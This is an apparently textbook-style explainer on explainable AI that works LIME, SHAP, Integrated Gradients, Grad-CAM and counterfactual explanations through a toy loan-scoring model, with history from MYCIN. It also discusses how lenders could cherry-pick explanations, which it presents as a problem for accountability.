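# Explaining black-box machine learning decisions to gain acceptance: methods, evidence and limits

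## Black boxes, explanations and acceptance

A black box is a machine learning model whose inputs and outputs people can see, but they cannot follow how it reaches a particular output. Hospitals, courts and lenders use such models for decisions that matter a good deal to the people affected. The field of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) develops ways to make those decisions understandable, largely in the expectation that people will then trust and accept them. That is a claim about psychology, and even if it is true, the model may not deserve to be accepted.

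### What a trained model is

A model is a program whose rule for turning inputs into outputs came from data. Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan. It gathers past cases, each with a known outcome and a set of features (inputs such as income or years in the current job). A training procedure starts with arbitrary numbers, called weights, and uses them to compute a prediction for each past case. It then measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats the process many times. The result is a fixed function from features to a score. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that researchers often mean just this function when they write "the model".

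The function can be simple. With three features, it might be s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b, with approval whenever s is above zero, and a loan officer could check any decision on a calculator. A neural network stacks many such sums. Each unit adds up the weighted outputs of the layer below, makes a simple change to the total, such as replacing a negative value with zero, and passes the result on. A network with 100 features, two layers of 1,000 units and one output has 1,101,000 weights, and large language models have billions.

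### Why the reasons stay hidden

Sometimes a model is a black box simply because it is secret. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) describes black boxes as systems whose decision model is "either not comprehensible to stakeholders, or secret". Even a three-feature formula is a black box if a company keeps it secret, and disclosing the formula would fix that.

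Disclosing a model does little to make it understandable if it is very large. Jenna Burrell, in a 2016 account of opacity, attributed part of the problem to technical illiteracy. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) replies that literacy often makes no difference, because people who could in principle understand a network still cannot in practice when it has too many weights and connections for anyone to go through.

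A harder obstacle is a computation that matches no human concept. Training keeps whatever combination of features lowers the error, even if no one has a name for it. A unit deep in the bank's network might respond to some blend of income, postcode and length of employment that no lender has thought about. Someone could recompute that unit's value and still have no reason to give the applicant. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* calls a system opaque in principle when there may be no one, user or developer, in a position to understand it. It says this is often to be expected in machine learning, because training produces part of the program, not necessarily under human oversight. "In principle" may be too strong, because researchers can already match some patterns inside neural networks to recognisable concepts, though only partially.

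The terms "white box" and "black box" cause some confusion. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a proposal for certifying machine learning applications, classes learned models as white boxes because an inspector can have full access to their internal states. But an engineer at a bank may be able to read every weight in a model and still be no more able than a rejected applicant to say why the model turned the applicant down. For the purpose of explanation, that model is still a black box. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* separates "prediction opacity", which concerns the trained function, from "learning opacity", which concerns how training arrived at that function. Explanation methods for users mostly address the trained function.

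### Whitening the black box

The idea of a black box, a system known only from the outside, is older than machine learning. It was prominent in cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and communication in machines and living things, where writers also spoke of "whitening" a box as an observer worked out its contents. Glanville (1982), in *Inside every white box there are two black boxes*, called a box white when an observer "believes that he knows" what is going on inside it, so a box can be white to an observer who is mistaken about it. The term is still used in current research. The subtitle of *AcME* (2021), a paper on a fast explanation method, includes the phrase "whitening of the machine-learning black box". Whitening a model means making its decisions understandable enough for people to trust and accept them.

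Using explanations to gain acceptance of black-box decisions rests on the assumptions that explanation brings understanding, understanding brings trust, and trust brings acceptance. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) say it is commonly believed that explanation inherently raises trust. They set out to test this belief because earlier studies had given mixed results.

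Explaining a model's decisions doesn't always lead people to accept them. The explanation may misdescribe the model, or the reader may not understand it. A reader may also understand it perfectly and trust the model less. If a bank's model rejects people because of their postcode, an accurate explanation should make loan officers trust it less. A rise in trust after people see explanations therefore doesn't, by itself, show that the explanations are good.

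### From MYCIN to the DARPA programme

The chain goes back at least to MYCIN, a program that researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections. MYCIN was an expert system whose rules, eventually about 450, came from medical specialists rather than from training on data. Its explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter by MYCIN's developers, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the rule behind the question the program was asking, written in the programming language LISP. The group then saw that the same rule in English would give a physician a partial justification. Randall Davis turned the command into WHY and added a companion command, HOW.

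*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) illustrates the WHY and HOW commands. During a consultation, the program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. If the physician types WHY, the program shows the rule it is applying and the conditions it has already established, which are that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to live with or without oxygen). Under the rule, if the infection also did not come from the hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria. Typing WHY again shows the next goal up, for which the program needs to know the family. HOW shows the rules or the physician's own entries that established a given fact.

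The program produced these displays by looking up and down a stored record of the rules it had applied. The explanations therefore had high faithfulness, meaning that they matched what the program computed. They could still be unsatisfying because the rules left out the medical knowledge that justified them, and students in particular found the rules hard to learn from.

In the same chapter, MYCIN's developers write that users who understand how a system reaches its conclusions on several test cases, and find the process reasonable, "will be more likely to trust its conclusions on new cases". They list acceptance as one of five aims of explanation, along with understanding, debugging, education and persuasion. A later survey of physicians supported this emphasis.

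A neural network has no such rules to print, so the problem of explanation returned, and was harder to solve, when these networks became the most capable models. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, launched an explainable AI programme in 2016 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. Its aim, quoted by Atf and Lewis, was to let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Because the aim was appropriate trust, an explanation that leads a user to distrust a bad model counts as a success.

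### What acceptance means

Acceptance covers willingness to use a model's decisions, to follow them, to submit to them or to approve them. Studies measure at least four different things under that name:

- Stated trust is the trust people report when someone asks. It is cheap to collect. Of the 90 studies that Atf and Lewis pooled, 60 measured trust mainly with surveys and questionnaires.
- Reliance is what a user does: a physician or loan officer follows the model's advice in their own decision. Reliance is appropriate when the user follows advice that is right and overrides advice that is wrong. Following wrong advice is over-reliance.
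- The person whom the model judges can consent to the process beforehand, or let the result stand without an appeal. Silence is weak evidence, since people also fail to appeal because they do not know that they can.
- A regulator or a buyer can approve the model for use. Scientific American reported on US defence analysts who were enthusiastic about a model on one condition, that they could explain it to a decision maker such as the secretary of defense.

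The defence analysts show how much these can differ. They liked the model themselves but held back because of the next person in the chain.

What happened to MYCIN itself is a clearer example. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared ten prescriptions for each of ten difficult meningitis cases: MYCIN's, those of five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student, and the treatment the patient had received. Eight outside specialists rated them without knowing that a computer had written some. They judged MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable in 65% of ratings, against an average of 55.5% for the five faculty specialists, and no human prescriber scored higher than MYCIN. Ten cases is a small sample, but the program performed well and could explain its advice.

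MYCIN was never used on hospital wards. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the developers' closing chapter, records that the team planned a hospital trial but never ran it, and stopped work on the infectious disease rules in 1978. The obstacles it lists have little to do with understanding. A consultation meant typing answers to 50 or 60 questions, some about data already held on other computers in the same building. The program ran only on equipment that hospitals lacked. Physicians at a teaching hospital may not have needed or wanted the help. "Acceptability is different from high performance," the chapter concludes. Because no ward physician had the chance to reject MYCIN, the case cannot show that physicians would have done so, but it does show that accurate advice and faithful explanation were not enough to bring a system into use.

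People can accept a bad model because its answers look right. In a talk that the University of California, Irvine reported, Sameer Singh, a computer scientist there, described a classifier that a student built in a few hours to tell wolves from dogs. It seemed to work at first. Singh warned that researchers without insight into such a model "can easily be misled". Another image classifier had learned to recognise horses by a copyright tag that happened to appear on horse pictures. Its answers on those pictures were correct, so people who saw only the answers had no reason to object.

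Studies need to measure whether people accept a model separately from whether it deserves acceptance. Atf and Lewis borrow two terms for what a designer may be doing. "Trust enforcement" means presenting selected information to produce trust, while "trust empowerment" means providing all the relevant information and letting people decide how much to trust the model. An explanation can serve either purpose, and asking people only whether they trust the model doesn't show which one it served.

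### Three routes

One option is to keep the black box and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training to account for the model's output. It may be an attribution, which scores each feature's share in one output relative to a baseline (a reference input or set of inputs). It may also be a counterfactual explanation, which states what change to the input would have changed the decision, or a stand-in model, a simple model that imitates the black box. Language models can also write out a chain of thought, intermediate text that precedes the answer, and readers often take it as an explanation. All of these raise the worry that the explanation may not be faithful, meaning that it may not reflect how the system produced its output. MYCIN's explanations were faithful with almost no extra work. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* points out that the simple arguments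 people give for their own complex decisions are often justifications after the fact. It opposes requiring such arguments from machine learning systems until some method can ensure that the explanation represents the real chain of causes.

Another approach is to avoid the problem by using an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow its computation. Rudin (2018) urges this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. The three-feature loan formula is an example of such a model. The choice then depends on how much accuracy, if any, is lost by keeping the model simple.

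The remaining route leaves the reasons for decisions unexplained and relies on validation, which means gathering evidence, mostly by testing, that the system does what its use requires. Validation needs a specification, a testable statement of what the system must do and on which inputs. Engineers can validate the whole system or each component, meaning a part with its own inputs, outputs and task. *Trust in AI* (Shen, 2022) takes the boldest position in favour of this route, arguing that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust and that interaction with the black box is both.

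Others have less confidence in testing. MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* accepts that black-box testing gives some confidence but notes that a transparent system can be checked in further ways. It quotes Nusser (2009), who says that people in safety-related fields distrust neural networks even when their accuracy on the available data is very high. Glanville (2017), in *Darkening the Black Box*, goes further and calls the whitening of a box that merely repeats its behaviour "illusory", because past consistency does not guarantee future consistency. This objection applies less broadly to a model whose weights no longer change, since the same input will give the same output tomorrow, barring deliberate randomness. The danger comes from untested inputs, and its seriousness depends on how well the specification describes the inputs the model will receive in use.

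### What different kinds of evidence can show

Comparing these routes requires combining quite different kinds of evidence. A mathematical proof can establish that no explanation method of a certain type has some desirable property for every model that meets the stated assumptions, which no amount of testing could do. But it does not establish whether real models meet those assumptions or how people will react.

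Laboratory tests check an explanation method against a known answer. A researcher can build a model whose rule is known, for instance one that uses only two of its twenty features, and see whether the explanation picks out those two. Success is evidence that the method is faithful on models like that one, but whether it is also faithful on a large network trained on messy data remains a matter of judgement. Yu and colleagues used a different kind of known answer, the pathogen that doctors eventually identified in each patient. MYCIN's treatment covered the pathogen in all ten cases, but so did the treatments chosen by four other prescribers, so the researchers needed the opinions of the eight specialists to distinguish among the five.

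Only experiments with people can show how an explanation affects its readers. If researchers assign explanations at random and deliberately make some of the model's advice wrong, they can measure whether explanations cause appropriate reliance or over-reliance. However, the participants are often not professionals, and their choices have few consequences.

Field studies observe models in real use, with real consequences and the conditions that experiments remove, such as typing, time pressure and liability. They are the best evidence on whether people use a system, but usually poor evidence on why, because an explanation feature is seldom introduced without other changes. MYCIN's developers lacked this kind of evidence, and later wrote that their blinded evaluation provided "no information about whether the system would be used in practice".

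## Methods that score each input's influence

A loan model small enough to check by hand shows what attribution methods compute. It gives each applicant the score

10 + 20A + 10B + 30AB

where A is 1 for a steady income and 0 otherwise, and B is 1 for low debt and 0 for high debt. The bank approves anyone who scores 50 or more. It also records a third feature, C, say whether the applicant has a landline telephone, which has no effect on the score. An applicant with nothing in their favour scores 10. Steady income alone brings the score to 30, low debt alone to 20, and the two together to 70, because the last term adds 30 points only when both are present.

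Attribution methods can disagree about the same applicant and the same model because they follow different rules for reducing an input's effects to one number. Suppose a model gives an approved applicant 70 points. Steady income adds 20 points to an application with high debt and 50 to one with low debt, so how many of the 70 points are credited to steady income depends on the method's rule.

Researchers still rely on the best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, which date from 2016 and 2017. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) reviewed 30 recent surveys that together covered over 100 explanation algorithms. About 91% of the algorithms appeared in fewer than ten of the surveys, and LIME and SHAP were among the few that appeared more often. The count reflects what researchers write about, which may differ from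 what banks and hospitals use.

### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, needs only the ability to run the model on new inputs, so it works with any kind of model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure:

1. Describe the case as a set of parts that a reader can recognise, such as the words of an email, the patches of a photograph or the favourable features of a loan application.
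2. Make altered copies of the case with a random selection of parts switched off. A word disappears, or a patch turns grey.
3. Run the model on each copy and record the output.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between copy and original, and σ, the width, sets how fast the weight falls with distance.
5. Fit a linear model to the weighted results, using no more than a chosen number of parts. Its coefficients are the scores.

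For the approved applicant with all three features, there are only eight versions to try, counting the original. Suppose LIME runs each once, with a width at which each switched-off feature halves a version's weight. The best-fitting linear model is −3.3 + 40A + 30B, so steady income scores 40, low debt 30 and the landline 0. The scores for income and debt become 35 and 25 with a very large width, which makes all eight versions count equally, and approach 50 and 40 with a very small one. The analyst has to pick the width, and neither the model nor the data determines which one is right.

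A LIME score of 40 means that steady income adds 40 points in a linear model fitted around this applicant. That linear model may be a poor match for the black box. Here it gives the approved applicant 66.7 points where the black box gives 70, and it gives an applicant with nothing in their favour −3.3 where the black box gives 10. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that some models are so nonlinear, even close to the case being explained, that there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing the result to the user. LIME can also fail because the parts it switches on and off are the wrong ones. For example, switching patches of an image on and off will not reveal why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

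LIME can still give people a good reason to reject a model that looks accurate. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. The explanation of one prediction gave high scores to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

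LIME runs the model once for each altered copy of the input. In 2016, a laptop took under three seconds to explain a prediction by a random forest, a model that here combined 1,000 decision trees, using 5,000 copies. Explaining an image network's prediction took about ten minutes. Because the copies are random, a second run can give different scores. Sovrano and colleagues rate LIME 1 out of 5 for stability, but their ratings are expert opinion rather than measurement. They started with estimates from ChatGPT and revised them based on the literature.

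### SHAP and Shapley values

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats a model's features as the players and its output as the winnings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics, traces this idea to earlier work by Štrumbelj and Kononenko.

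The calculation starts from a baseline, here an applicant with no favourable features. It switches the features one at a time to the actual applicant's values and measures the change in score at each step. The changes depend on the order of the switches, so the calculation averages each feature's changes over every possible order. If income comes before debt, steady income adds 20 and low debt then adds 40. If debt comes first, low debt adds 10 and steady income then adds 50. The landline adds nothing in any order. The averages, called Shapley values, are 35 for steady income, 25 for low debt and 0 for the landline.

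In general, for n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have baseline values. The second bracket is therefore the marginal contribution of feature i, the change in output when i joins S. The first bracket is the share of all feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Steady income contributes 20 when it joins the empty set, which has weight 1/3, or the set with only the landline, which has weight 1/6. It contributes 50 when it joins the set with only low debt, which has weight 1/6, or the set with both the landline and low debt, which has weight 1/3. The weighted total is 10 + 25 = 35.

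The three values add up to 60, which is the applicant's score of 70 minus the baseline's score of 10. Scores have this property, called completeness, when they sum to the model's output for the case minus its output for the baseline. When the baseline is a set of inputs, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) define completeness using the average output over the set (*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*). Shapley values always satisfy completeness, because the steps in any order lead from the baseline to the case. LIME's 40 and 30 add up to 70, which is 10 more than the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's.

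Completeness guarantees the right total but doesn't determine how it is divided among the features. Giving all 60 points to the landline would also be complete. Shapley's rule meets three further conditions. A feature that never changes the output gets zero, two features with interchangeable roles get equal scores, and if one model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs. Shapley proved that no other rule meets all four conditions. Lundberg and Lee proved a similar result for explanations of models. Both proofs take the function v as given, so someone still has to decide what v(S) means.

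#### Which output, and what counts as absent

That decision includes which output to explain. The bank's model produces a score, but the applicant cares about approval. Income leads debt 35 to 25 when the score is explained. If the output is instead 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, steady income and low debt each get half the influence, because neither is enough for approval alone.

Few models can run with an input missing, so SHAP has to replace each feature that is not in S. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) notes that SHAP users commonly take a set of past cases as the baseline, which means running the model with values from many of them and averaging the results. The interventional version draws these values without regard to the features in S, while the conditional version draws them only from cases that share the values in S. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the conditional version,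 then simplified the calculation by assuming that features are independent.

Interventional and conditional values can disagree badly when features are correlated. Suppose half of the bank's past applicants had steady incomes, half had low debt regardless of income, and everyone with a steady income had a landline while no one else did. The average score is 32.5, and the approved applicant scored 37.5 points above it. The interventional values divide this difference into 21.25 for steady income, 16.25 for low debt and 0 for the landline. The conditional values are 10, 17.5 and 10. The landline gets as much credit as income under the conditional values, even though the model doesn't use it, because having a landline reveals that an applicant has a steady income.

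Researchers disagree about which version to prefer. As Sarpong and Commey recount, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum favour the interventional version for almost all uses. Aas, Jullum and Løland object that it tests the model on cases that never occur, such as an applicant with a landline but no steady income, where the model's output is guesswork. The landline's 10 points would mislead a bank that wants to know what its own model uses. But the objection still matters, because a large network may behave oddly on impossible applicants, and the interventional scores would include that behaviour.

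#### How SHAP relates to LIME

LIME and SHAP are closer than their descriptions suggest. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if the weight of a copy with k of the n features switched on is

(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of n. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or n, which forces the linear model to match the black box exactly at the baseline and at the case. On the same eight versions of the loan application, this method, called Kernel SHAP, gives 10 + 35A + 25B. The difference from LIME's 40 and 30 comes entirely from the weights.

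An exact calculation needs 2ⁿ values of v, which is over a million for 20 features, so Kernel SHAP usually uses a sample of them. For models built from decision trees, TreeSHAP computes exact SHAP values much faster by using the trees' structure. Sarpong and Commey say SHAP's strongest use is on tables of data, such as credit records, and recommend interventional TreeSHAP as the default there.

### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

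A gradient method scores each feature by its gradient, or slope, which is the rate at which the output changes as that feature alone changes by a tiny amount. This requires features that can vary smoothly, so let A and B take any value from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning a fairly steady income. The slope for A is then 20 + 30B and the slope for B is 10 + 30A. For the approved applicant, they are 50 and 40. In a neural network, a single backward pass, the same operation used in training, computes all the slopes, so gradients require the least computation of any attribution method.

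Gradients are misleading where a model's output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-input network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. When the input is 2, the slope is zero, so the gradient gives the network's only input no credit for the output. Likewise, if a bank's score stopped rising above a certain income, income would get no credit for the scores of the highest earners.

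Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, collects slopes along the whole way from a baseline x′ to the case x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the case. The integral is the average slope for feature i along that line, and the method multiplies it by how much the feature changed. Between the empty application and the approved one, A and B both rise from 0 to 1, so the slope for income rises steadily from 20 to 50, averaging 35, and the slope for debt rises from 10 to 40, averaging 25. The scores are complete because adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change in output.

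Computers approximate the integral by taking slopes at a number of points, and completeness can be used to check whether there are enough. With 20 equal steps, taking the slope at the end of each, the loan scores are 35.75 and 25.75, and their sum exceeds the gap of 60 by 1.5. With 100 steps the excess is 0.3. Sundararajan and colleagues say 20 to 300 steps are usually enough. For example, *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), which studies models that detect depression from recordings of brain activity, used 100 steps with Captum, a software library for attributions. It tried two baselines, a silent signal and random noise with the same statistics as real recordings.

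Integrated Gradients and SHAP agree on the loan model, but they can disagree on others. Suppose a lender's limit is the smaller of two amounts, one based on income and one on collateral, and an applicant has 1 for income and 3 for collateral. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole limit to income, because income is the smaller amount along the straight line from zero to the applicant's values. The Shapley values are one half each, because neither amount raises the limit while the other is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues, who use this function as an example, call it "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

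### Heatmaps

When the inputs are pixels, the scores usually appear as a heatmap, a coloured overlay that is brighter where scores are higher. Any of the methods above can produce these scores, but maps of single pixels tend to be speckled and hard to read, so *Grad-CAM* (2016) scores regions instead. It applies to convolutional networks, image models whose layers consist of grids called feature maps. Each grid marks where in the image some learned pattern occurs.

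Grad-CAM computes the slope of one class's score, say "horse", with respect to every position in every grid of the last convolutional layer. The average slope over a grid becomes that grid's weight. The method then adds up the weighted grids and replaces negative totals with zero (the ReLU step), which gives the map ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ), where Aᵏ is the k-th grid and αₖ is its weight. Finally, it stretches the map to the size of the image. If the bank's model read scanned payslips, such a map might highlight the box with the employer's name.

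A bright region means that patterns there, at that layer, raised the score for the chosen class. The values do not add up to the output, and the map omits evidence against the class. Sarpong and Commey also note that averaging the slopes can produce maps that misrepresent the prediction, which a later variant, HiResCAM, corrects by not averaging. A map also shows which region mattered but not which property of that region. For the classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag, a good heatmap would highlight the tag, and a viewer would see the problem at once. If the classifier relied on coat colour instead, the map would highlight the horse and look reassuring.

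### Cost, choices and meaning

The methods differ widely in how much computing they need and in how much they leave to the analyst.

| Method | Scores for the approved applicant (A, B, C) | Work for one explanation | Main free choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 40, 30, 0 if each change halves the weight | One model run per altered copy, often thousands | Parts, replacement values, number of copies, width, number of parts shown |
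| SHAP | 35, 25, 0 | 2ⁿ values if exact, fewer with sampling or for trees | Baseline, interventional or conditional version, sample size |
| Gradient | 50, 40, 0 | One forward and one backward pass | Output to explain, whether to keep the sign |
| Integrated Gradients | 35, 25, 0 | 20 to 300 passes | Baseline, path, number of steps |
| Grad-CAM | Images only | One forward and one backward pass | Class, layer, colour scale |

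If the approved applicant lost their steady income, the score would fall by 50 points, from 70 to 20. The Shapley value is only 35 because it also averages in the case where debt is high, which doesn't apply to this applicant. The gradient does equal 50, but only because this model is linear in A once B is fixed. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for models as flexible as neural networks, complete attributions can be no better than guesswork for predicting what a change in a feature would do. All of these scores describe the model rather than the borrowers, so they don't show that steady income causes people to repay.

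### Why the baseline decides the answer

Suppose an applicant with a steady income, a landline and high debt scores 30, and the bank refuses the loan. Against the baseline used so far, the applicant with no favourable features, steady income gets 20 and debt gets 0. This is useless as an explanation of the refusal, because nothing counts against the applicant and the only unfavourable feature, high debt, gets 0. The arithmetic is still correct. The baseline applicant also has high debt, so debt cannot account for any difference between the two applicants' scores.

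The gap from a fully favourable applicant, who scores 70, is −40, and debt accounts for all of it. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), written at the bank Wells Fargo, derives a formula for models with two features and an interaction, and the formula gives the same result. Debt's own term contributes −10 and the interaction −30. A third possible baseline is the mix of past applicants from the landline example, used with interventional values.

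| Baseline | Baseline score | Gap to the refused applicant | Steady income | Debt | Landline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No favourable features | 10 | +20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Mix of past applicants | 32.5 | −2.5 | 13.75 | −16.25 | 0 |
| All features favourable | 70 | −40 | 0 | −40 | 0 |

Each row is complete, and each explains why this applicant scored higher or lower than a different comparison. Switching to Integrated Gradients would not help, because it gives the same scores as SHAP in the first and last rows. LIME also has a baseline, which is the set of values it substitutes for switched-off features. If it only switches off favourable features that the applicant has, debt never varies and again scores zero.

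The choice of comparison group also has a large effect in more realistic models. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) trained a model on simulated credit records and compared declined applicants with others who had narrowly passed. Comparing each declined applicant with the most similar narrow passers, instead of a random selection of them, changed the main reason for the refusal in 32% of cases. Removing the model's errors, by replacing it with the true formula behind the simulated data, changed the main reason for only 6.8% of applicants. The data were simulated, so the 32% is not an estimate for real lenders.

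One of these applicants had a recent, seriously late payment and was using 53% of their credit limit. The randomly chosen applicants who passed also used 53% on average, but only about half had ever paid late. When the applicant was compared with this group, late payment accounted for all of the refusal and credit use for none of it. The similar applicants who passed had all paid late at some point, but used only 27% of their limits. In the comparison with this second group, credit use became the main reason, contributing 1.14 against 0.61 for late payment. The applicant's record and the model were the same in both comparisons. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this applicant because the change was unusually large.

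The choice of baseline determines which question the scores answer, so it should depend on who is asking. *The Explanation Game* (2019) argues that the person receiving the explanation should consciously choose the comparison. Nair and colleagues list several options for a refused loan, including a typical approved applicant and the nearest point at which the model would approve. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) suggests a baseline that matches the applicant on every feature they cannot change, so that only changeable features receive scores. It also concedes that sometimes no baseline is more compelling than another.

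Images have the same difficulty. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed an all-black picture as the natural baseline for object recognition, since a network detects nothing in it. But Integrated Gradients multiplies each slope by the pixel's distance from the baseline, so a black pixel then always scores zero, even if the model recognises black cats by their colour. Sarpong and Commey consider a zero baseline almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average picture.

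Averaging over many baselines is a common way to make the scores depend less on any one of them, and *FRInGe* (2026) reviews several versions of it. Someone still has to decide which cases go into the average. *Do not explain without context* (2021) computed SHAP values for a single loan applicant against all applicants, against defaulters only and against those who had repaid, and found that a feature's importance depended on the comparison group. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) shows that a feature can even appear to protect an applicant from rejection when the applicant is compared with the whole training set.

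Recent work mostly asks researchers to state the baseline. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) advises reporting it with the attribution, because maps from different baselines may not resemble each other. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns that an "important" variable may be the one that differs most from the baseline. Stating the baseline matters even more when the explanation is meant to win acceptance. Every row in the refused applicant's table is correct, so a bank could choose the baseline that gives the most palatable reason without stating anything false, and an applicant who sees only the scores could not tell.

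## Counterfactuals, stand-in models and models readable by design

The refused applicant with a steady income, high debt and a landline got three different attributions from three baselines, and the bank could choose among them. A counterfactual explanation seems to avoid that choice because it compares the application with the closest one that the model would have approved. For this applicant it would read, "If your debt had been low, you would have got the loan." Low debt raises the score from 30 to 70, above the 50 needed. No other single change works, because losing the income would lower the score to 10 and giving up the landline would leave it at 30.

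### The search for the smallest change

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed telling people subject to automated decisions what the decision depended on, without disclosing the model's internal workings. They hoped this would help people understand a decision, contest it, and learn what to change. The EU's highest court has since hinted that such information may satisfy data protection law.

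Training keeps the data fixed and adjusts the weights. The search for a counterfactual keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input:

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original case, x′ the altered one, y′ the output the person wants, and d the distance between the two cases. The number λ sets how heavily missing y′ counts relative to the distance. In practice, the computer solves for x′ with a small λ, then repeatedly raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough to y′.

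Suppose the refused applicant's debt, B, can take any value from 0 (high) to 1 (low), so that the score is 30 + 40B. The target is 50, and a full move from high to low debt counts as a distance of 1. With λ at 0.001, the best compromise is a small reduction in debt, to B = 0.19, which gives a score of only 37.5. With λ at 0.01, B is 0.47 and the score is 48.75. As λ grows, B approaches 0.5, so the smallest sufficient change is to move debt halfway from high to low. Because the score approaches the target from below, a bank should aim slightly above its cut-off.

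The result depends on how d measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, a measure of how far past cases typically lie from the median. Dividing by it makes changes cheaper in features that vary a lot. Adding absolute changes, rather than squared ones, tends to concentrate the change in a few features, which makes the answer easier to read.

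They tried several distance measures on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. They asked what would have to differ for a student to get an average prediction. With a plain squared distance, one answer was an earlier grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4. The distance they recommended gave believable numbers. For one black student, it changed the exam score from 28 to 33.5 and the student's race to white.

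That answer is useless as advice but excellent as evidence, because it shows that the prediction depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, since it describes only some of the things the decision depended on.

Researchers have since added requirements. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) lists the most common: the change should flip the decision, be small, involve few features, leave alone what the person cannot alter, and lead to a realistic case. Realism matters most for images, where pixel changes too slight for a viewer to notice can often flip a classifier's label. Such changes meet the requirement to be small but do not explain the decision.

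### Several answers, and someone to choose

Suppose an applicant has neither a steady income nor low debt, and both features can vary from 0 to 1. The applicant can reach 50 points with a fully steady income and debt halfway to low, or with low debt and an income six-tenths of the way to steady. The first option requires slightly less total change if both features count equally (1.5 against 1.6), but the second requires less if a change in debt counts for less than four-fifths as much as the same change in income. The model doesn't determine how to weigh the two changes. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) ran ten counterfactual algorithms on one applicant from an Australian credit dataset and got answers that varied widely.

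The bank can therefore choose its explanation again, this time by choosing how to measure distance. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) describe a made-up applicant, a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. The model would approve her if she were a man earning €28,000. This takes two changes, so it is the best explanation for a lender that has promised the fewest changes. The model would also approve her if she were 31, earned €26,000 and had a permanent contract, which takes three changes. A lender that wants to hide the role of gender can look at the candidate explanations, pick the second, and then announce that it ranks them by geometric distance, which is 1.025 for the second and 1.044 for the first.

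Both statements are true of the model, and both distances are reasonable. Hinns and colleagues found that even an auditor with full access to the procedure often can't tell selected explanations from honest ones, because honest explanations often differ from each other by more than the effect of selection. They recommend fixing the procedure in advance.

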